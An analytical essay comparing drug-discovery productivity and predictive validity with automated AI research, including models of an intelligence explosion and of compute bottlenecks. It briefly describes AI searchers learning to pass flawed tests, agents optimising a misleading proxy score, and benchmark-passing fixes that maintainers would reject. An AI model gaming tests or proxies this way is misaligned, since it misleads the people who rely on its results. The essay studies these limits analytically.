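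Cancer research gives a less extreme case. From 1955, the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds on two fast-growing lines of mouse leukaemia cells. The screens found drugs that work well against childhood leukaemia and a few other fast-growing cancers but do little for most patients with advanced cancer. So a test can have high validity for one group of diseases and low validity for another. Scannell and colleagues call the range in which a test works its "domain of validity", a term from physics, and complain that drug researchers seldom state it.

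Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that validity falls over time because the best tests fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. A good animal model of stomach acid leads to good ulcer drugs, after which there is little money in finding another. Researchers move on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor, and keep using those models because nothing better exists. Other possible reasons for the fall in drugs approved per dollar include regulation and competition from old drugs.

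### Objections to the model

Almost nobody knows ρ for any real drug test. To measure it, a company would have to give patients a representative sample of compounds, including those its tests had rejected, which would be unethical and ruinously expensive. With four tests and a final outcome, there are also ten correlations to estimate. A critic could add that anyone can explain a disappointing decade by supposing that ρ was low. Scannell and Bosley make a similar complaint about the "low-hanging fruit" theory, which holds that the easy drugs have already been found. Its proponents tend to judge how hard the remaining drugs are to find by how hard it is to find drugs.

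Scannell and colleagues accept much of this. They compare predictive validity to dark matter, which also explains many observations and "largely defeats direct measurement". But they reply that companies already act on beliefs about ρ whenever they choose a test, so they should make those beliefs explicit. For example, a scientist might say that a test's correlation with the result in patients is probably 0.7, and almost certainly between 0.4 and 0.8. A group can make such an estimate by scoring a test on specific questions, such as whether the animal gets the disease for the same reason that people do. For Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to set up one such scheme and then a week or two to apply it to each rodent model.

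In a few areas where people have already taken many drugs, researchers can also directly measure how well a test predicts a drug's effects in people. Scannell's talk includes a plot of results from one of the better laboratory tests for liver damage, from about 2017, against how dangerous each drug turned out to be. The correlation is weak, and any cut-off strict enough to stop the worst drugs would also reject many safe ones.

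The model's results also depend on good candidates being rare. If 31 percent of candidates were good and a test with ρ = 0.5 passed the top 1 in 1,000, then 91 percent of those that passed would be good. Raising ρ to 0.6 would increase that share to 97 percent, and testing ten times as many candidates would increase it to 95 percent, so the choice between them would matter little to a company. Scannell and colleagues say their results apply when fewer than about 10 percent of randomly chosen candidates would succeed. That covers the laboratory stages of drug discovery but not late trials, where a large share of the drugs are good.

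Finally, Scannell and Bosley's model assumes a bell curve. They repeated their analysis with other distributions and got results that were "sometimes identical, often similar, but sometimes predictably different". Their 2022 paper describes the message as consistent across a wide range of conditions. That is fairly reassuring about how much ρ matters, but less so about the extremes, where high-throughput search picks its candidates. In the normal model, a stricter threshold always gives a better set of candidates as long as ρ is above zero, but this can fail with real tests. For example, a screening robot might look for wells that have gone dim, when 1 compound in 10,000 absorbs the light without touching the protein. A company that takes the top 1 in 10,000 might then get little else, and buying more robots would make things worse. In such a case, Scannell and Bosley's model overstates the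 benefit of brute force.

The model also leaves out learning. Its candidates come from a fixed population, whereas a chemist (or an AI system) uses the last round of results to design the next. This learning leads to better candidates if the test is good, but if the test is bad, it makes the searcher better at passing the test.

### From drugs to AI research

Forethought expects that soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. These automated researchers would propose enormous numbers of changes to AI models. In the model's terms, Y is a change's result in a small training run or on a benchmark, and R is its effect on the finished AI model, or on how useful people find it. The gain from the extra proposals then depends on how closely Y predicts R.

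This step from drugs to AI research is an inference, and no prominent writer appears to have applied Eroom's law to automated AI research. The closest work is *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which cites the law in a discussion of AI scientists in general. It notes that after an AI system proposes a new medicine, trials can still take a decade. It predicts faster progress in fields where a computer can check the results.

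Computers can largely check the results of AI research quickly, but that alone does not make the drug record a poor guide to it. The argument from predictive validity still applies, because a computer can check a result in seconds and still be checking the wrong thing. When Decoding Bio asked Scannell about AI in drug discovery, he warned that an AI system that learns from bad disease models will only produce "wrong answers" faster. He thought some of the first drug companies built around AI had done roughly this by choosing tests that were easy to automate.

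AI researchers have one great advantage over drug researchers. They can measure ρ without harming anybody, if they are willing to use a lot of computing power. A company could take a random sample of changes, including some that failed in small runs, try them all at full scale and compare the results with those from the small runs. In practice, developers have good reason to save computing power. Hugging Face's engineers, for example, confidently drop changes that hurt a small model, so they would rarely learn that one of them would have helped a large one.

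*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare case in which researchers measured the correlation and saw it improve. Their AI agents spent 34 days on a contest to predict how human cells respond when particular genes become less active. The official grader accepted only two entries a day, so the agents judged their 4,550 experiments with a local proxy test, and the team submitted 47 entries.

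The first proxy had a correlation of 0.24 with the official score. It tested predictions on cells that were too similar to the training data, so the predictions looked better than they were. A second version used cells unlike any in the training data, as the contest did, and the correlation rose to 0.79. On day 16 the system found that a change had lowered the proxy score but raised the official one. The proxy's cells had much more detailed measurements than the contest's, so the system discarded some of the data to match, and the correlation reached 0.88.

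In the worked example with 1 good candidate in 100, a test at ρ = 0.24 that passes the top 1 in 1,000 gives a set that is about 6 percent good. Ten times the throughput would raise that to about 8 percent, while a ρ of 0.88 would raise it to about 89 percent. The real improvement was surely smaller, because the entries got better over the month on both measures, and that shared trend pushes up the correlation. Wang and colleagues also counted how often a proxy correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the official score. The first proxy was right in 2 of 6 cases, and the last one, which they built for the final phase of the contest, in 7 of 10.

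Even so, most of the large gains followed a repair to the proxy, more frequent official results or an update to the research software, and few came from a new kind of model. The official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, which put the entry in the top 8.4 percent of 1,458 teams. The largest gain came after a human researcher noticed that one of the six parts of the score had been zero in every entry. The agents could not see the problem because no change they tried had moved that number. If that is typical, an automated laboratory would struggle when the test itself needs to be questioned.

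As one remedy, *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes that automated research use a quick measure of progress to steer experiments and a separate, protected final check that never feeds back into them. It predicts that this separation will produce fewer false discoveries. The separation would stop agents from learning to pass the final check, but it would not make the quick measure more valid.

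### What an AI company can learn from its own tests

In the debate about AI, Reed (2026) states this worry most directly in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed thinks that automating AI research won't quickly produce a superintelligence that is good at everything, because a system cut off from the world would have nothing reliable to aim at. He writes that progress would be "bottlenecked on signal".

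He begins by arguing that AI systems get good at what they have practised, and that companies lack the data to let them practise most things. The internet is full of advice on running a company or winning an election, but it holds no step-by-step record of anyone doing so. Code is the main exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Better algorithms could help a system learn more from each example, but not where there are no examples.

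Reed doubts that a company could simulate the missing experience, for two reasons. First, automated researchers would have no way to check whether a simulation of an unfamiliar task was any good. Second, some information does not exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a product until somebody offers it to them, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He compares the result to playing a twelve-hour board game, where he prepares for weeks and the first few minutes usually ruin his plans.

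Reed's evidence that tests mislead comes from a finding about SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can fix bugs in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accepted. A company could raise its score on such a benchmark without producing more fixes that maintainers would accept.

This is more pessimistic than Scannell and Bosley's model, in which ρ stays the same however hard a company searches. If Goodhart's law applies, ρ falls as the search intensifies, because the search increasingly selects compounds that score well only because of flaws in the test. More throughput could then do harm directly, as with the compounds that absorb light.

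But Reed's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He claims that skill in coding and AI research, where computers can check much of the work, won't turn into skill at curing Alzheimer's disease or managing a large firm. He doesn't claim that automation will fail to speed up coding or AI research. What counts as R therefore matters a great deal, because the same benchmarks could predict a model's usefulness to programmers rather well and its usefulness to a hospital hardly at all.

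Reed is also describing an isolated laboratory. AI companies sell their systems and see what customers do with them, and Reed agrees that this would supply the signal such a laboratory lacks. But he argues that capabilities would then arrive only as fast as businesses adopt AI, which is much slower than the pace of computation. He calls part of his case a guess and warns readers to expect bombast.

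Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open language models, raises doubts about AI research itself in *State of play of AI progress* (2025), an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He is responding to AI 2027, a forecast in which automation makes AI research up to 100 times faster within a few years. Part of his answer is that benchmarks are training goals, though many people conclude that AI is getting better at everything when scores on a new one shoot up within a year or so. He says companies don't train on the test questions, but they will pay thousands or even millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical.

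He also thinks that research is messier than the forecast allows. It could speed up a hundredfold only if computing efficiency and the difficulty of writing code were all that held it back. In his experience, researchers spend much of their time looking through data, forming hunches and occasionally committing a large training run to one. AI systems are heading towards rapid trial and error on narrow signals such as the loss, and he doubts that this would have led anyone to build GPT-3. In his own work on a model called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial data for teaching the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. He says this was a lucky find that nobody could have reached by trying to raise a score.

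In March 2026 Lambert returned to the subject in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. AI agents were by then running small experiments by themselves, and he expected them to take over routine optimisation, but he still thought progress would be closer to linear than explosive. He pointed out that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Over 90 percent of the difficulty in the final stages of training lies in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse elsewhere, and an agent that optimises a single metric is badly suited to that.

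He adds that thousands of copies of similar AI systems will tend to have similar ideas, which Scannell and Bosley's model does not account for. In the model, a company that tests ten times as many candidates gets ten times as many independent chances of a good one. If many of the proposals are near-duplicates, it gets fewer, and effective throughput grows by less than the number of agents.

Most of Interconnects' case rests on one experienced researcher's judgement, with few measurements, and he has since revised that judgement. In 2025 he doubted that automated research would look like an obvious acceleration. By 2026 he expected the year to "feel like a huge step", though not the start of a runaway process.

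A reader who expects a rapid intelligence explosion replied in a comment on the 2025 Interconnects essay. The reader agrees that faster coding alone won't be enough, and expects it to speed up research about threefold, compared with fivefold in AI 2027. The larger speedups in that forecast come later, from AI systems that are better than the best human researchers at the whole job, including having good hunches. The reader thinks companies could train for this by measuring whether an idea improved a model, at least at small scale, and rewarding the AI system that proposed it. They could also train AI systems to predict the results of training runs.

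This reply concerns ρ, a test's predictive validity. Scannell and colleagues count an experienced scientist's gut feeling as a test with its own predictive validity, and an AI system that could forecast the outcome of a full-scale run would be a very good test. Automation might then improve the quality of the search as well as the quantity. But most of the forecaster's training examples would come from small runs, because they are cheaper. Unless a company also pays for enough large runs, the forecaster will learn to predict the results of small runs, which are only a proxy for full-scale results.

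## The view that AI research will escape the drug industry's pattern

Someone can accept that fast search is wasted when tests are weak and still expect automated AI research to go well. Drug companies automated the making and testing of molecules, but those molecules couldn't help with the research. When an AI company improves its AI systems, the improved systems will work on the next improvement. Its tests also run on computers and are quicker than drug tests.

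### Fast, cheap and accurate feedback

Daphne Koller, who taught AI at Stanford before she founded the drug discovery company insitro, argues that AI systems advance rapidly when they can learn from feedback that is fast, accurate and cheap (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). A compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, rejects invalid code within seconds, but finding out whether a drug works takes a trial in patients. More computing power can't make a degenerative brain disease progress faster, so researchers still have to wait to learn whether a drug worked.

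Koller divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism behind a disease, finding a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. Most of AI's visible progress has come in the second task, where laboratory tests give quick, numerical results. She argues that the industry is getting good at making drugs, but often ones that act on the wrong mechanisms.

The history of drug failures supports Koller. According to Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the notes that accompany her essay, poor absorption and similar problems caused about 40 percent of failures in 1991 but only about 10 percent by 2000, after companies introduced quick laboratory tests for those properties. Failures for lack of efficacy did not improve over the same period. So automation helped drug discovery where the quick test measured the right thing.

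Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that efficacy takes years to measure, especially in chronic diseases. Deep Phenotype puts the time from choosing a candidate to launch at 108 months, and patients are taking the drug or being followed up for 54 of them. AI could realistically remove 12 to 18 months, or 11 to 17 percent of the total. This is an estimate built from published averages, but a company that did everything else instantly would still need the 54 months, so it would only double its speed.

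AI research does not have to wait for results from patients. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that AI agents can rapidly test changes to AI systems and see which ones accelerate their own progress, while advances in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

Reed thought that companies lack the right kind of data for training AI to do most kinds of work. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI research is different, because the companies that build the models also produce the relevant data, mainly examples of people doing AI research.

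Koller was writing about drugs, and applying her contrast to AI research is partly an inference. It also slightly overstates how quickly AI researchers can test ideas. A compiler shows whether a program is valid, but testing the idea behind it requires a training run, which took a day and a half in Hugging Face's standard test and can take three months or more for a leading model. The wait for results in AI research therefore falls between that of a compiler and that of a clinical trial, and is much closer to the compiler's when the change is small.

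### Cheaper experiments and gains that build on each other

Experiments on computers get cheaper as the software improves, whereas clinical trials have become far more expensive. Forethought points out that if better algorithms allowed people to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But AI companies keep building larger models, and experiments near the largest scale don't get cheaper if the scale keeps rising. Davidson told the publication Transformer that limited computing power was the strongest objection to his view.

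The gains from separate improvements to AI models also multiply. Suppose one team halves the computing power a model needs by improving its training, and another halves it again with quantization, which stores the model's parameters with fewer digits. The company can now run four copies with the computing power it used for one. Drugs seldom combine like this, since a better ulcer drug doesn't improve an asthma drug.

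Small gains in AI research are worth having because they multiply. Thirty-five changes that each improve a model by 2 percent would double its efficiency (1.02^35 ≈ 2), whereas a drug that is 2 percent better than the existing treatment is unlikely to earn back the cost of its trials. This affects Scannell and Bosley's model, in which the quality of a test matters most when good candidates are very rare. They don't discuss it, but if a 2 percent gain counts as good, good candidates are probably much more common in AI research than in drug discovery. But a 2 percent gain is easy to confuse with chance, so the test needs to be more precise.

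### The loop

Forethought's 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts its analysis from the point when AI systems can do every task in AI research. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day:

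10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may be too optimistic at first. Forethought calculates that if an early system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The computation needed would then fall as the software improved.

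This workforce improves the software. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, and those copies improve the software again. But people tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

Eth and Davidson express the balance as a single number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. Software doubles when a company gets twice as much research out of the same chips, either because each copy of the AI needs half as much computing power or because the copies are better at research.

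It follows that total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for software to double once. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work, but there are twice as many workers. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, this is less than one and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows down.

Suppose, for example, that r = 2, that researchers have done 100 units of work by the time automation arrives, and that the next doubling takes 30 days. For that doubling, total effort has to reach 100 × √2 = 141, which takes 41 units of new work. The company then has twice the workforce. For the following doubling, total effort has to go from 141 to 200, which takes 59 units. That is 1.41 times as much work for twice as many workers, so it takes 0.71 times as long, or about 21 days.

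With r = 0.5, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises much faster. Total effort must quadruple each time software doubles, from 100 units to 400 and then to 1,600. The second doubling therefore requires 1,200 units of effort, compared with 300 for the first. If the first doubling again takes 30 days, the second takes 60, because a workforce twice as large has four times as much work to do.

| Doubling of software | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
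|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 60 days | 30 days | 21 days |
| Third | 120 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Fourth | 240 days | 30 days | 11 days |
| Fifth | 480 days | 30 days | 7.5 days |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 930 days | 150 days | 84 days |

Taken literally, r = 2 leads to infinite progress by about day 102, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software nears the physical limits of what a given set of chips can do, but they see no reason why the first fully automated systems should already be close to those limits. Humans are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible. The systems will also probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up, so there should be a lot of room to improve.

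Even with r = 0.5, a company can get a burst of fast progress without an explosion if automation shortens the first doubling of software performance to about a month. Software would improve by equal amounts each month and be about 13 times better after twelve months, compared with four times better if it doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates it does now. In the second year it would less than double.

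Drug research has no such loop, because a new drug does not find the next one. The industry had to pay for every increase in research effort with more money, and even a high r would not have changed that. Davidson has estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware, higher than nearly any estimate for software, yet chips improved fast for decades without explosive growth. Better chips do help engineers design chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, but people still had to do most of the work. Full automation would remove that limit in AI research, while partial automation would create a much weaker loop.

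### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r for fully automated research yet, but researchers can estimate it from past research done by people. They compare how fast some kind of software became more efficient with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Forethought collects such estimates from several fields, most of them by the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
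|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its estimate ranges widely, from 0.8 to 2.4. They roughly calculated the figure for algorithms in general themselves, and advise particular caution with it. In their calculation, the median algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year while the number of US programmers grew by about 7 percent.

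They then raise the estimates, because most of them cover only training efficiency. Including gains from fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better tools might double r. Counting new abilities, as well as old abilities at lower cost, might double it again. Their best guess for today's r is about 1 to 4.

Eth and Davidson then lower their estimate of r to between about 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed supply of chips. In the past, researchers had more computing power every year, and some of the best ideas may have worked only at a previously unavailable scale. With a fixed set of chips, researchers would run out of such ideas.

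Those are the two cases in the table of doublings, and the outcomes at the ends of the range differ greatly. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if the hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene, but add that nobody can be confident either way. This is a weaker claim than many readers take from their report, but still far more optimistic than the drug record suggests.

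### Three imaginary companies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, avoids estimating r. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much worse a company would do with slower researchers, and use the answer to judge how much better it would do with faster ones. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 chip.

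| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

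AutomatedCorp stands for a real company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. They do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, so each chip runs 50 times slower relative to their thinking. This is why the company has so few chips for so long in the table.

SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and none of its best people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. If losing that much labor slows a company at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is about twentyfold. He thinks a speedup above that would bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year, even after accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

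He anticipates the complaint that large teams waste effort. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, but NormalCorp has only five times SlowCorp's, and he treats the two steps as about equally valuable. That amounts to assuming that extra staff count for much less in a big company:

5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Another objection is that companies may already have a sensible balance between labor and computing power. Greenblatt compares this with growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly help. He doubts that AI research is similar, since the computing power available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and progress never depended on keeping it within a narrow range. He also imagines aliens whose researchers really are as slow as SlowCorp's. They could have the same worry that faster researchers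 would hardly help, and they would be wrong. He sees little reason for people to be more confident than the aliens, unless there is some specific reason to think that gains from faster research stop at human speed.

One reader replied to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that the scarce resource might be experiments close to full scale, whose number has not grown much. The reader doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, because they may be too weak to show anything. This worry is about predictive validity as much as computing power. Greenblatt answered that an automated company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would set the company back a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which a company moving 20 times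 faster would soon recover.

The thought experiment makes people state a view they can check for consistency. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do a third as well as NormalCorp, for example, should expect automation to bring about a threefold speedup. But nobody has run the experiment, so that speedup is inferred from a guess about SlowCorp.

The same exercise gives a very different answer for drugs, though applying it to them is an inference, not Greenblatt's own argument. A drug company whose staff worked 50 times faster would still have to wait for trial results from patients. By Deep Phenotype's estimate of how much time AI can remove, the company's drug would arrive only 12 to 18 months sooner in a 108-month process. The company could start more projects, but each would need its own trials and funding.

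### How close current systems are

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published the most prominent case for an explosion. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work.

They list drug development, computer hardware and agriculture as fields where researchers have had to work much harder to sustain the same progress. They still conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion in AI, but stress that the data are limited and the models simplified. Their main evidence comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 percent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and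 only the last excludes values below 1.

To turn these into a speed, they write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is research labor, λ measures how much extra labor speeds up progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ ÷ β. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

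The calculation assumes that r stays constant and nothing else gets in the way. The paper describes the evidence on whether compute would be an obstacle as mixed, and reports no direct evidence on whether the time needed for long training runs would be. But the calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump from the arrival of millions of automated researchers.

The result also depends on λ. A λ of 1.4 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' warning that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same r, the method gives about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5, so even an r well above 1 can produce a fairly gradual acceleration.

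Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, the point at which AI systems can keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labor or computing power. They say gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Anthropic has reported that the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Tentative extrapolation suggests that by mid-2028, AI systems will be able to complete research projects that last months.

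Handing over a quarter of the work to AI does not necessarily speed up research by a quarter, because people may still be doing the slowest parts. The authors also mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### What the estimates measure

Critics can fairly object that r rests on very little data. The estimates cover only a handful of areas, some as remote from language models as chess, and the intervals are wide. The estimates of research effort are also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who had published papers in an area. If a neighbouring field supplied many of the ideas and grew at a different rate, this count gives the wrong r, and Chan and colleagues say the error could go in either direction.

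Growth in computing power is a more serious problem because it biases the estimates upward. The number of researchers and the supply of chips grew over the same years, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research effort probably came from bigger experiments. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, brings large gains when developers have a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when they don't. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have missed its value.

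The output side of r may also be a proxy. Analysts usually measure efficiency by the training compute a model needs to reach a fixed test score, but the feedback loop depends on how much research AI systems can do. If each measured doubling in efficiency raised their research output by only 41 percent, which is half a doubling on a log scale, then a measured r of 1.4 would correspond to a true r of 0.7. Progress would then slow down instead of accelerating.

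Drug discovery shows that a high r for one step can be a poor guide to the whole process. The 800-fold rise in chemists' output over two decades is nearly ten doublings. If real research spending grew by its long-run average of 8 percent a year, total effort doubled a little over twice in that time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of about 4, the top of Forethought's range, yet the industry went on producing about as many drugs as before. This comparison is rough, and neither Forethought nor Scannell makes it.

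AI researchers have a good reply to part of this. If engineers halve the computation needed to run a model without changing its answers, the company can run twice as many AI workers on the same chips, without relying on a test to predict the gain. This gain, called inference efficiency, measures the workforce much more directly than the number of molecules a chemist makes. But the existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether the two have similar returns.

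Other omissions could mean that the true r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but even a large group of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. An AI system with much better ideas could therefore add more to research than its measured efficiency suggests.

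The equations come from economists who tested them on growth of a few percent a year. An explosion would involve much faster growth and millions of researchers, and some problems can only be solved one step at a time. Better estimates would need data on how AI companies divide their R&D spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, much of which only the companies have.

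## The view that compute and waiting time will cap the speedup

Some economists and AI researchers expect automation to speed up AI research a good deal and then stop helping. AI systems would take over more and more of the work until the pace of research was limited by something they cannot supply, such as chips for experiments or the days an experiment takes. They usually agree that better AI systems are better at AI research, but they doubt that this feedback can continue for long with a fixed stock of chips.

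The same reasoning applies to any kind of research. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on a field, "from cancer therapeutics to software design", depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly bottlenecks hold back the rest.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest form of the argument comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If that part takes a share p of the original running time and becomes s times faster, then

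speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speedup never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p), however large s becomes. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the formula to scientific research. If AI does 40 percent of the work ninety times faster, the whole job goes only about 65 percent faster.

A drug program gains even less. By Sertkaya and Berger's estimates, work before human trials takes 31 of a drug's 147 months of development, so p is 0.21. If AI made that work ten times faster and left the trials and the regulator's review alone, the speedup would be

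1 ÷ (0.79 + 0.021) = 1.23

Instant laboratory work would raise the speedup only to 1.27. The 31 months probably leave out much of the earlier search for a target and a molecule. If, for illustration, that search took another four years, p would rise to 0.41, and a company that did everything before the trials instantly would be only 1.7 times faster.

Suppose that waiting for training runs takes up 30 percent of the time in AI research and that AI speeds up everything else. If everything else becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07) = 2.7. If it becomes a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is about 3.3, and no AI system could push it past 3.33, so most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

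The 30 percent is also an illustration, and the ceiling on the speedup depends heavily on it. If waiting took 10 percent of the time, the ceiling would be tenfold, and at 5 percent it would be twentyfold. So Ryan Greenblatt's guess of a twentyfold speedup is possible under Amdahl's law only if AI can speed up more than 95 percent of the work.

### Reorganizing the work

These calculations assume that researchers would keep working in the same way, and they probably wouldn't. If thinking became plentiful while training runs stayed slow, a sensible company would put more thought into each run. It could design experiments that answer several questions at once and stop hopeless ones early. If such changes halved the waiting time per finding, the ceiling in the example would rise from 3.3 to 6.7. Duraisamy calls his use of the formula simplistic because it holds the bottlenecks fixed.

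Computer scientists had a similar debate in the 1980s. John Gustafson observed that people who get a bigger computer usually use it to take on a bigger problem, rather than to finish the old one sooner. The part of the work that can't be split among processors then becomes a smaller fraction of the total. An AI company might likewise use cheap labor for projects that nobody would have attempted before, such as rewriting all of its training software to save a few percent of its computing power.

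Amdahl's law can also overstate the speedup. A human researcher waiting for one run usually works on something else. An AI system that finishes all its other work within the hour can fill the wait only by starting more runs, which need chips. Compute then becomes the constraint, and the speedup depends on how well researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking more.

### Trading labor for compute

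Economists describe this kind of trade with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. For AI research it combines research compute, K, and research labor, L, whether human or AI, into effective research effort, F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labor, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any lack of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of either one puts a ceiling on F. If σ is exactly 1, F becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns to labor.

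Take σ = 0.5, equal weights and compute fixed at 1. Both outer and inner exponents become −1, so

F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/L)

F is 1 with one unit of labor, 1.8 with ten, and 1.998 with a thousand. An unlimited supply of labor at most doubles output. This is Amdahl's law again, with p = 0.5 and s = L. Other values of σ give very different ceilings.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labor |
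|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, makes less than a twofold difference to the speedup when labor increases tenfold, but it determines nearly all of the speedup when labor increases a millionfold. We can therefore learn little about what happens after full automation from a period when the ratio of labor to compute changed only modestly.

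In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Forethought's Tom Davidson questions the estimates that economists usually borrow for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital. Estimates for ordinary industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speedup at between twofold and a hundredfold. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a cap of five- or sixfold. But these studies typically compare situations in which the ratio of labor to capital differs by about a factor of two, and they count extra workers, not smarter or faster ones.

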